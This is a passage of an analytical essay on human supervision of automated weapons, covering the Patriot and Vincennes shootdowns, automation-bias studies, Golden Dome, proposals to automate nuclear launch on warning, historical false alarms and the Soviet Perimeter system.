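After the Tornado was shot down, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take an extra human step. On 2 April a Patriot unit detected what looked like a ballistic missile, and its tactical director ordered the launchers to be made ready. He meant only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killing its pilot. Hawley wrote that the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

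A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had been successful against missiles. It engaged nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of them did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of those flights, or about one in 20,000. Because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles, even that low rate meant that two of its 11 targets were friendly, a precision of about 82%. Axelsson described the same base-rate problem for intrusion alarms.

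The task force criticised the poor identification of friendly aircraft, the poor sharing of information between units and the largely automatic way crews used Patriot. It suggested giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. An automatic procedure that suited a heavy missile attack was a poor choice when attacks were rare and many friendly planes were flying.

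Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot crews for decades, was more concerned about the people. He concluded that crews trusted the automation uncritically, and that the Army had turned them from operators into supervisors without preparing them for the harder job of noticing when the system was wrong. A machine is in practice fully automatic if its crew lacks the skill to overrule it. He wanted training that would build expertise instead of drilling routine steps.

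### The USS Vincennes

More human control would not necessarily have prevented such deaths. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack, though it was climbing on a scheduled flight. People decided to fire, and the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft's altitude correctly.

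According to the Navy's investigation, the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the Stark had lost 37 sailors a year earlier. One officer associated the airliner with a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft. Others reported that the plane was descending. The investigators thought that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

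The equipment probably contributed too. The screens showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so sailors had to compare readings during the battle. Aegis had also replaced the airliner's track number with another. Some later analysts think the captain asked about the old number, which by then belonged to a descending American aircraft far away.

Aegis would have done better than the crew only if its rule had excluded a climbing aircraft that gave a civilian signal. Under a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching from an Iranian airfield, it would have killed the same 290 people. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby with less advanced equipment, judged that the plane was not a threat. So people had enough information to get it right, at least on a ship that was not already in a gunfight.

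The Vincennes crew ignored correct information from their system, while the Patriot crews accepted incorrect information from theirs. A supervisor therefore has to know whether the machine is right.

### Whether a supervisor catches the error

People sometimes overrule a machine correctly, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Controlled experiments give a better idea of how often this happens.

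Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to fly a simple simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers also had to notice when the system failed to correct a fault. They caught only about 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to monitor the system, and they did much better even when its reliability was constant. These results suggest that supervisors are least alert when a machine has been dependable and they have other work, which are conditions air-defence crews generally face.

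Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave an automated aid that was usually right to some of their 80 student volunteers and no aid to the others. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who watched the gauges themselves. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

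Professionals can also act on false warnings. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, using a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. The pilots who received the warning shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there.

In a simulated targeting task, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that software's mistakes tended to do more damage when the software recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those with the most knowledge were less likely to do so.

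None of these experiments reproduces a missile attack. Most of the volunteers were not soldiers, and nobody was in danger. Real danger might make people check more carefully, but it also leaves less time, and the Patriot and Vincennes cases give little reason to expect better checking. The results suggest that a supervisor will catch some of a machine's errors, but will probably miss many of them when the machine is usually right and the decision has to be quick.

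That can still be worth having, because a veto has a cost of its own. Let v be the share of false engagements that the supervisor stops, and w the share of real ones that the supervisor wrongly stops or delays too long. With p, C and L as before, a veto does more good than harm when:

(1 − p) × v × C > p × w × L

The Patriot figures of 2003 give p = 9/11. If the supervisor catches a third of the errors, and shooting down a friendly plane does as much harm as letting a missile through, the veto helps only if the supervisor wrongly blocks fewer than about 7% of the interceptions of real missiles. If letting a missile through does ten times as much harm, the limit falls below 1%. So a crew defending a crowded city against frequent attacks may do better without a veto, while a crew with few missiles to stop and many friendly aircraft overhead probably needs one.

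### A minimum of five seconds

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defences that must act without any delay would be exempt. The group also wants suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before they receive a contract.

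The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps noticeably up to about seven seconds. It calls five seconds a conservative minimum and accepts that people also need good training and displays.

Some of the evidence for these numbers comes from driving research. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people short animated videos of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the cars. Their estimates of position stopped improving after between 7 and 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Speed is one of the main things a Patriot operator has to judge. Recognising traffic is also easier than recognising that a computer has mistaken a friendly jet for a missile.

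The proposal's best evidence that supervision fails comes from Patriot, which would probably qualify for its exemption for time-critical defence. The group also writes that at ten seconds or less the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless, which makes a five-second minimum hard to defend as a safeguard. Mistakes have happened with much more time than that. The Patriot battery had a full minute before it shot down the Tornado, if the British inquiry was right, and the Vincennes had nearly four minutes before it shot down an airliner.

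A delay can also use up all the time available for defence. A Phalanx has only five seconds to act against a missile travelling at 300 metres a second. If 20 missiles arrive together and one operator spends five seconds on each in turn, the decisions take 100 seconds, longer than the 90 seconds between first sight and impact. The exemption deals with this objection, but only by leaving out the fastest weapons.

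The rule would have more effect where speed matters less, such as with an armed drone searching for vehicles. A five-second delay would do little harm there, and commanders would have to justify removing the human decision. The rule's value would depend on what the weapon does when the time runs out. If it fires unless someone objects, a distracted operator approves the shot by doing nothing, whereas a weapon that waits for approval at least requires the operator to act.

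### Golden Dome and the rising missile

The United States plans to extend missile defence from particular places to the whole country with a programme called Golden Dome. In April 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, told senators that defending Guam was like guarding a single jewel in a museum, while Golden Dome was like guarding the entire museum, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). Existing systems such as Patriot can operate alone, but Golden Dome would connect them with other sensors and weapons in one automated network. Guetlein aims to have a working capability by the summer of 2028.

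The most demanding part would be satellites carrying interceptors that hit a missile while its engines are still burning. A burning rocket is bright and slow compared with a warhead in space, and it has not yet released any decoys. But a long-range missile with solid fuel burns for only about three minutes, and one with liquid fuel burns for four or five.

Suppose that a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and that sensors need 60 seconds to detect the launch and track the missile. In the remaining 120 seconds, an interceptor averaging 4 kilometres a second can reach a missile up to 480 kilometres away. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the reach falls to 360 kilometres. The area each satellite can cover is proportional to the square of its interceptors' reach, so the defender needs about 1.8 times as many satellites. With a full minute for approval, it needs four times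 as many. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the time an interceptor takes to accelerate, but the need for extra satellites is why designers would want to remove the human decision.

In August 2026 Guetlein said he wanted to let commanders choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", as Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports. He expected them to move towards full automation as a battle became faster than people could follow. He said the programme was using AI mainly to combine data from many sensors and would also need it to choose the best weapon for each threat.

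With an adjustable setting, commanders could require a human order to fire in peacetime and allow more automation during an attack. But in a surprise attack, the system will still be on its peacetime setting when the first missiles come, and a person may not have time to change it. Commanders would also be turning on full automation in a crisis, when unusual flights are most likely to confuse the sensors.

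Contractors expect to reduce the number of people involved. At a 2025 industry event, Dan Wald of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton described moving people from in the loop to on the loop, and replacing about a dozen of them with two, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). An attendee said the reason was that an attack by Russia or China could involve hundreds of missiles. Two people could not examine hundreds of tracks in a few minutes, so they would mostly be deciding whether to trust the system as a whole.

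The space interceptors may never enter service. Twelve companies have passed the first of four tests, and Guetlein will not decide on production until after the last, as Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* reports. The programme plans its first attempts to intercept a missile for June 2029.

If they do enter service, they will lack most of the features that made close defence suitable for automation. In close defence the target flies straight at the defender, but a missile's destination is uncertain while its engines burn, because it can still change course. There were more than 250 attempts to reach orbit in 2024, and no country has ever fired an intercontinental missile at the United States, so almost every rising rocket is harmless. Planners could exclude known launch sites and announced flights, but a test from a new site or a secret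 launch might still look like an attack.

Some of the planned interceptors would also strike far from the defended place, inside the atmosphere, which in practice means in another country's airspace, where debris could fall on people. An interceptor might also destroy a missile's engines but not its warhead, which could then land short of its target, possibly in a third country. The directive's exemption for local defence covers bases, ships and vehicles and would be hard to extend to such a weapon, which would therefore probably need senior approval. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines the sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This would bring reviewers closer to the part of Golden Dome where a mistake would begin.

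A Phalanx that fires by mistake usually only wastes ammunition, but mistakenly destroying another country's test missile or satellite launch with an interceptor would be an attack on that country's territory. If that country had nuclear weapons, its leaders might have only minutes to judge whether a larger attack was coming.

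## Launch on warning and the proposal to automate it

*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead lands. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, and a president who wanted to launch on warning would have a few minutes to decide. In 2019 two American nuclear specialists proposed letting a machine launch on warning, following choices the president had made in advance.

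### From the satellite to the launch order

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, and one fired from a submarine takes about 15 (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*). Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a series of false alarms and described how sensors would report an attack in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Infrared satellites would detect the missiles' hot exhaust shortly after launch. Coastal radars would pick up submarine missiles within minutes, and northern radars would pick up land-based missiles several minutes later.

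In 1980 four command posts assessed these reports: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's main and backup command centres. All four received data directly from the satellites and the main coastal radars. Only NORAD received the rest of the data, and it sent its analysis to the others.

If the data looked threatening, duty officers held a conference. If they couldn't dismiss the threat, a second conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third would bring in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a similar series of conferences today.

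A military aide carrying a briefcase that holds the war plans always accompanies the president. The president chooses an option and proves their identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon and Strategic Command, SAC's successor, turn the choice into a short coded message and send it by several routes at once, including satellites and aircraft. Missile crews check the codes, and two people must act together to launch.

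Neither account gives a time for every step. The table spreads the steps over a 30-minute flight, and all its times except the flight time are illustrative.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the exhaust |
| 1–10 | Duty officers confer, and northern radars begin to pick up the missiles |
| 10–13 | Senior officers confirm the attack and reach the president |
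| 13–20 | The president hears the assessment and chooses a response |
| 20–25 | Commanders send the order, and crews check it and launch |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

The president has seven minutes to decide in this schedule. Lowther and McGiffin say "at most, six", and in a later article they quote a figure of less than ten. The schedule doesn't work for a submarine missile, which lands in 15 minutes, because the steps before and after the president's decision take 18. Officers would presumably hurry or skip some steps, but the president might still hear of the attack only just before the first explosion.

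The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, an aide in President Carter's White House, to say that a submarine had fired a missile off the coast of Oregon. It was a false alarm, but he said afterwards that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. This was probably the alarm of October 1979 that Hart and Goldwater traced to an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

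### Missiles that have to leave or be lost

The president has reason to decide quickly because missiles in silos can't move. The United States has about 400 of them, and an attacker knows where they are. If the president waits for proof that the attack is real, such as an explosion, most of the missiles may be destroyed. But a missile can't be called back or disabled after launch, so a mistake made in a hurry can't be undone.

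Bombers can take off on a warning and come back. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC kept armed bombers in the air, but by 1980 it kept them on the ground and relied on the warning system to give them time to escape. In the memorandum *False Missile Alerts*, Defense Secretary Brown (1980) explained to Carter that SAC therefore had to raise the bombers' readiness on any sign of missiles, however unlikely. Starting the engines was reversible and did little harm if the sign was false, so SAC's commander could order it on his own authority. The president kept the authority to order an irreversible response.

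The United States doesn't say whether it would launch on warning, launch after the first explosions, or wait until the attack was over. Hays writes that U.S. plans include elements of all three, and that the ambiguity is deliberate, so that an attacker can't be confident a surprise attack would work.

### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

Lowther and McGiffin argue that new weapons are shrinking the time available to respond to an attack. They cite stealthy cruise missiles, which are hard to detect on radar, and hypersonic cruise missiles, which might strike six minutes after launch, according to a RAND engineer they quote. They also worry about weapons that would hit the command system first, leaving the president unable to understand the attack or send an order.

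The proposal divides the work into three steps: detecting the attack, deciding on a response and directing the forces. The president would decide in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. During an attack, artificial intelligence would detect the incoming weapons, choose the matching response from the approved options, and direct the forces to carry it out. Unlike the Soviet Perimeter system, it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

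This is pre-delegation to a machine. The president orders in advance a response to a specified event, and the machine judges whether that event has happened. The difficulty of ruling out a false alarm lies entirely in that judgement.

The article also lists three ways of dealing with the problem without automation:

- Build forces that can survive a first strike, so that the president can absorb it before responding.
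- Improve intelligence about an enemy's preparations and be ready to strike first.
- Put American missiles close to the enemy, so that its leaders are equally short of time and agree to arms control.

Lowther and McGiffin see drawbacks in each option. They call striking first "antithetical to American values", though perhaps better than the destruction of American society. Arms control would fail if one nuclear power, such as China, refused to take part. Striking first would also make false alarms a worse problem, because the president would act on signs that an enemy was about to launch, before sensors had any missile to detect. Giving the enemy's leaders less time would make them more likely to launch on a false warning of their own.

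The two are less certain about automation than their title suggests. They write that artificial intelligence is "no panacea" and may relieve the shortage of time only "to a small degree". Their main concern, they say, is that the country face the problem, whichever option it chooses. They also note that a program cannot practise nuclear war over and over, as it can the board game Go.

About five years later they proposed a revised design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. The president would meet with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each of a range of possible attacks. In manual mode, the system would process the warning data faster and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a choice and authorise the launch by itself.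 The president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy so.

They also added safeguards, requiring several algorithms of different design to agree at each stage and people to step in if the algorithms disagreed. Satellites and radar would still check each other. They oppose using any general-purpose AI and say that their approach avoids giving AI the authority to decide. That is true of the choice of response, but in automatic mode the machine still decides whether the country is under attack.

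Part of the new case for automation concerns presidents' inexperience rather than speed. American presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would first face the decision during a real attack. Rehearsing it in peacetime seems a good idea whatever one thinks of automatic launch, and needs no new technology.

The two modes also weaken the original argument, which began with the danger of a surprise attack. As with Golden Dome's adjustable setting, the system would probably be in manual mode when a surprise attack came and in automatic mode during a crisis, when leaders are already awake and watching.

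### How often the warnings were false

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980, roughly eight a month. Only four went on to the second stage, and none of the 147 involved a real attack. A machine set to launch at the first stage would have had 147 occasions to start a nuclear war by mistake in those 18 months, and one set to launch at the second stage would have had four.

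Nobody would propose such a crude machine, but the figures show how much people were doing to screen out false alarms. If the chance of a real attack had been 1 in 1,000 each year, an invented figure, and second-stage alarms had kept coming at the rate of those 18 months, about one in 2,700 of them would have been real.

Four false warnings show what the sorting involved.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way to the United States because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. In an explanation to Carter attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Harold Brown wrote that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who had their own lines to the sensors, noticed the contradiction within 60 seconds. The second-stage conference formally ruled the warning false in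 less than six minutes. By then fighters and the aircraft meant to serve as the president's flying command post had taken off. Brown called the episode reassuring overall but admitted to "real concern". Months of testing could not reproduce the exact failure, and Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

A faulty computer chip caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages to test the lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records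 that the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles after 12 minutes, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

NORAD's own screens showed nothing, because they got their data by another route. The sensors showed nothing either, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. Brown wrote that the right people had recognised the mistake within two or three minutes. The bomber alert still took 33 minutes to end, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off, as the procedure for the second conference required, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. NORAD then installed a program to catch the error, but the program missed it when it recurred three days later. The chip cost 46 cents, and the repairs to equipment, test procedures and facilities cost more than $16 million, according to GAO, the audit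 office of Congress.

The third warning came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted it because he expected a real American attack to involve more missiles and knew the system had been little tested. He reported a false alarm before he had proof, which came only when no missiles arrived. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the satellites had mistaken sunlight and clouds for missile launches. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following procedure. The story rests largely on his later interviews, so it isn't clear how many minutes he took to decide.

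The fourth warning was caused by a real rocket, which scientists launched from Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine, on a path that suggested a high-altitude nuclear explosion meant to blind Russia's radars, according to *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (Wright, 2015). The radar operators alerted a general, who passed the warning up the chain of command. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After a few minutes the Russians worked out that the rocket was heading away from their airspace. Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached the radar crews, according to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe.

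How close this came to disaster is disputed. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) questions that description. The Russian military maintained that its system had worked as intended and stopped the alarm in time. The PONARS Eurasia memo *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia has never officially disclosed the details.

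### Whether an automatic rule would have fired

The answer depends on the launch rule. The system could launch on any warning that reaches the command post or, more cautiously, only if satellites and radar both indicate missiles.

| Warning | Launch on any warning | Launch only if satellites and radar agree |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD test scenario, 1979 | Yes | No |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Yes | No |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Yes | No |
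| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Probably | Possibly |

The careful rule does well in the first three cases, which Lowther and McGiffin could fairly cite. In 1979 and 1980 the evidence against the warning was that a display contradicted the sensors, which a computer can detect faster than an officer can. Their later design would probably have referred both cases to a person, and it would have been in manual mode unless the president had changed the setting.

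The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is a harder case, because the sensor itself was wrong. Even algorithms with different designs might all have mistaken the sunlight for missile launches if they used the same satellite picture. Only a separate sensor could have corrected them, and ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Petrov doubted the alarm because an attack with only five missiles made no sense, but writing that reasoning into a rule would be dangerous. An enemy who knew that the machine ignored small attacks could begin with a small one, aimed at the capital.

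A crisis could also weaken the two-sensor rule, as it did in NORAD's old procedures. In 1983, a tense year, a machine that counted the tension as one of the two required signs of attack would have needed only a satellite warning as the other.

In 1995 two sensors might well have agreed, because there really was a rocket, giving off heat and moving through the air. The rocket's course showed that the warning was false. A rule that waited for the predicted point of impact would not have fired, but a rule meant to act before an explosion blinded the radars could not have waited long. Norway's launch notice would also have refuted the warning, but people failed to pass it on, and a machine could have checked it only if someone had entered it.

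In the illustrative timetable, an automatic system with a two-sensor rule could launch at about minute 10, compared with minute 25 for people. Against a missile launched from a submarine, the system would save fewer minutes, but they would matter more.

These cases show only how officers respond to false alarms. No country has suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so nobody knows how often the officers who dismissed these warnings would have dismissed a real one. The controllers had recognised the false data quickly, but an "air of confusion" followed while they looked for the source, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

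### O'Brien's objections

Less than a month after the first article, O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed its premise that time is running out. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle rides a large rocket and then glides to its target. Over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary missile, so the president would have slightly more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports but can't reach the bomber headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia built the new weapons to get past missile defences, as its president has openly said.

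He seems right about the total flight time, but not necessarily about the time left after confirmation. A glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres comes over a ground radar's horizon about 900 kilometres away, and at 6 kilometres a second it covers that distance in two and a half minutes. A ballistic warhead rises far above the atmosphere, where radar can see it much earlier. Satellites would still report a glider's launch, but the radar check that exposed so many false alarms might come very late. Radars further forward, or more satellites that can follow a glider, would help. An automatic launch system would have to wait for the same confirmation, so it would not solve the problem.

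His second objection is that the data would be unreliable. Before a war, an enemy will feed false information to the other side's sensors, and during the war it will destroy some of them and the communications that connect them. A Go program always has the exact position of every piece, but a nuclear warning system may have to determine whether a silent radar has failed, lost its connection or been bombed. O'Brien concedes that people would find this hard too, but he sees no sign that a computer would do better. He also asks how a computer designed to ignore lost data would outperform the people it replaced.

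O'Brien sees a role for AI in warning. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts didn't connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Software that connected such clues in time would be very useful to a president. He wants people to make the decision with AI's help, since nobody can hold a computer accountable.

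Lowther and McGiffin's later article doesn't mention O'Brien, but some of it bears on his objections. Requiring different algorithms to agree, and bringing in a person when they don't, partly addresses the problem of ambiguous data. It also brings back the delay in the confusing cases where a president would most want more time. The article doesn't explain what the system should do when sensors go silent because an enemy has destroyed them. It mostly restates the earlier claim about the speed of the new weapons and puts more weight on the growth of the Russian, Chinese and North Korean arsenals, which could let an attacker destroy more silos but wouldn't make missiles arrive any sooner.

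### Forces that can wait

The other remedy is to make sure that the country can still retaliate if it waits. A *second strike* is nuclear retaliation with forces that have survived an attack. Submarines hidden at sea are the main American example of such forces, and missiles on trucks or trains could be another. Field (2019) interviewed Michael Horowitz about the proposal in *Strangelove redux*. Horowitz thought that the United States would not build an automatic system because it is confident that it could always retaliate, so a few minutes more or less matter little.

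Under the earlier decision rule, submarines lower L, which raises the threshold for launching. Few warnings would meet that threshold before the first explosion.

Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting that a first strike would kill many Americans, perhaps including the country's leaders, and destroy part of its arsenal. Launching on warning would not prevent most of this, because nothing the president fires can stop warheads already on their way. An early launch could save lives only by destroying weapons that the enemy had held back, and the enemy might fire those before the American missiles arrived.

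A better objection is that surviving missiles are useless if nobody is left to order their launch, or if the order can't get through. Submerged submarines rely on very low frequency radio, which an aircraft can send through a long trailing antenna, and Hays says communicating with them in wartime is a persistent difficulty. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, backup equipment and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, which could keep a president aloft for extra hours. He also mentions the British practice in which the prime minister writes a letter to each submarine captain, to be opened if the government is gone. Such a letter is also pre-delegation, but the captain reads it after the attack and has hours or days to check whether the country still exists. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry letters like these.

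In 2019 the planned modernisation of American nuclear forces was expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and Lowther and McGiffin argue that switching to mobile land-based missiles would require radical changes to that plan. The United States planned to put missiles on trains in the 1980s but dropped the idea as the Cold War ended. O'Brien's suggestions would cost far less than mobile missiles, because the submarines already exist and the weak point is their link to the president.

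Another drawback of mobile missiles is that they are safest away from their bases, but moving them out looks like preparing for war. In the crisis that Hays imagines, Russia's dispersal of its mobile missiles is one of the signs that put American forces on edge. Submarines largely avoid this problem because some are always at sea, but they would stop being a safe reserve if an enemy learned to track them all.

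Building survivable forces would also leave the silos in place, and with them the temptation to launch their missiles before an attack destroys them. But a president with submarines in reserve could still retaliate after losing the silos, and so could risk treating an early warning as probably false.

### What governments have promised

American policy in 2025 ruled out Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, though a president can change such a policy. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that March that the country would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing as well as executing a president's nuclear decisions. This commitment covers the warning as well as the launch.

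In section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. A system that authorises a launch by itself is hard to reconcile with that policy, but a statement of policy is weaker than a ban with penalties.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Messmer describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, and proposes extending it to every nuclear-armed state or, failing that, getting each to make its own declaration. The wording is loose enough that Lowther and McGiffin could say a president who chooses the responses in advance is in control of the decision. The statement also didn't cover the use of AI to interpret warnings,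 and a false warning can mislead a president who has full control of the launch. The affirmation isn't a treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. More than 100 countries supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions don't bind governments.

The countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years. Before the one in 2022, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions. The spring 2026 conference in New York was an obvious place to seek the same promise from Russia and China. But these conferences adopt final documents only by consensus, so one government can block any wording. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed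 document. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

Any promise of this kind is also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but whether a command system is in manual or automatic mode may depend on a software setting that a government could change in seconds and would not let a rival examine.

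## Perimeter: retaliation if the leadership is destroyed

An attacker who fears retaliation may try to prevent it by killing the few people who can order it, which strategists call decapitation. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a machine to launch American missiles before the first warhead landed. The Soviet Union had built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, to meet the same danger, but it could launch nothing until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Soviet leaders kept the system secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from retired officers and designers, who disagree about how much the machine did by itself.

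### From a crisis to a launch

Perimeter worked as a chain of conditions. The journalist David Hoffman described them in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, as Beudot recounts in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article by an American specialist in nuclear command, added details of the radio links. Together they give this sequence:

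1. In a crisis the General Staff, the highest Soviet military command, switches the system on by sending a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that normally prevent lower-ranking officers from launching missiles.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground tremors, light, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure.
3. Equipment checks whether the system still has contact with the General Staff.
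4. If there are signs of an explosion and no contact, authority passes to a few duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. For about 30 minutes the rockets fly over the missile fields and transmit launch orders, and the nuclear missiles fire without any help from their local crews.

This is pre-delegation under strict conditions. If the line to the General Staff stays open, the leaders keep the decision, whatever has exploded.

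The command rockets avoided two weaknesses of the older arrangements. An attack would probably destroy cables and ground antennas, but a rocket in space would be out of reach. The older arrangements also relied on officers to act on launch orders. In Soviet exercises, many officers who received a launch order telephoned headquarters to ask whether it was genuine, and after a real attack there might be no headquarters to answer.

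Perimeter was slower than launch on warning, because the last missiles might not receive their orders until half an hour after the command rockets took off. It also did nothing to protect the missiles. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who once led the main staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike, and that few would be left. But in 1985 the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for long-range land-based missiles, with at least 6,420 warheads. If, for illustration, one launcher in ten had survived, about 640 warheads would have remained.

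### Ten years of development

In August 1974 the Soviet government ordered the command rocket from Yuzhnoye, a design bureau in Ukraine, according to the specialist website Missilery.info. Yuzhnoye planned to adapt one of its existing missiles and completed a draft design in December 1975.

Soviet leaders particularly worried about decapitation. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country until 1982, dreaded having to order a nuclear strike, and Konstantin Chernenko spent much of his time as leader in hospital. Soviet leaders also feared the Pershing II, an American missile that reached West Germany in 1983 and that they thought could destroy Moscow about six minutes after launch. The project had begun nine years before the missile arrived, but the missile may be why the leaders wanted to finish it.

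In November 1983 Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel under the Ural mountains, trying to send a radio signal out through the rock. He succeeded, which meant that rocket commanders might be able to direct a nuclear war from inside the mountain (West Hawaii Today, 2012).

The most important test took place on 13 November 1984. By Blair's account, the General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The radio station near Moscow then transmitted a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. From space, the rocket relayed the order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka, in the far east. American intelligence tracked both missiles, which took off 40 minutes apart, but thought the test was unremarkable.

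Perimeter went on duty in January 1985, according to Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, an article on a military history website. The article's account of the 1984 test agrees with Blair's but names a different type of command rocket. The difference hardly matters for how the system worked, but it shows that some details of even the best-documented test are uncertain.

### Whether people kept the last decision

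The accounts agree that the leadership had to switch Perimeter on and that the command rockets bypassed the missile crews, but they differ about the officers in the bunker.

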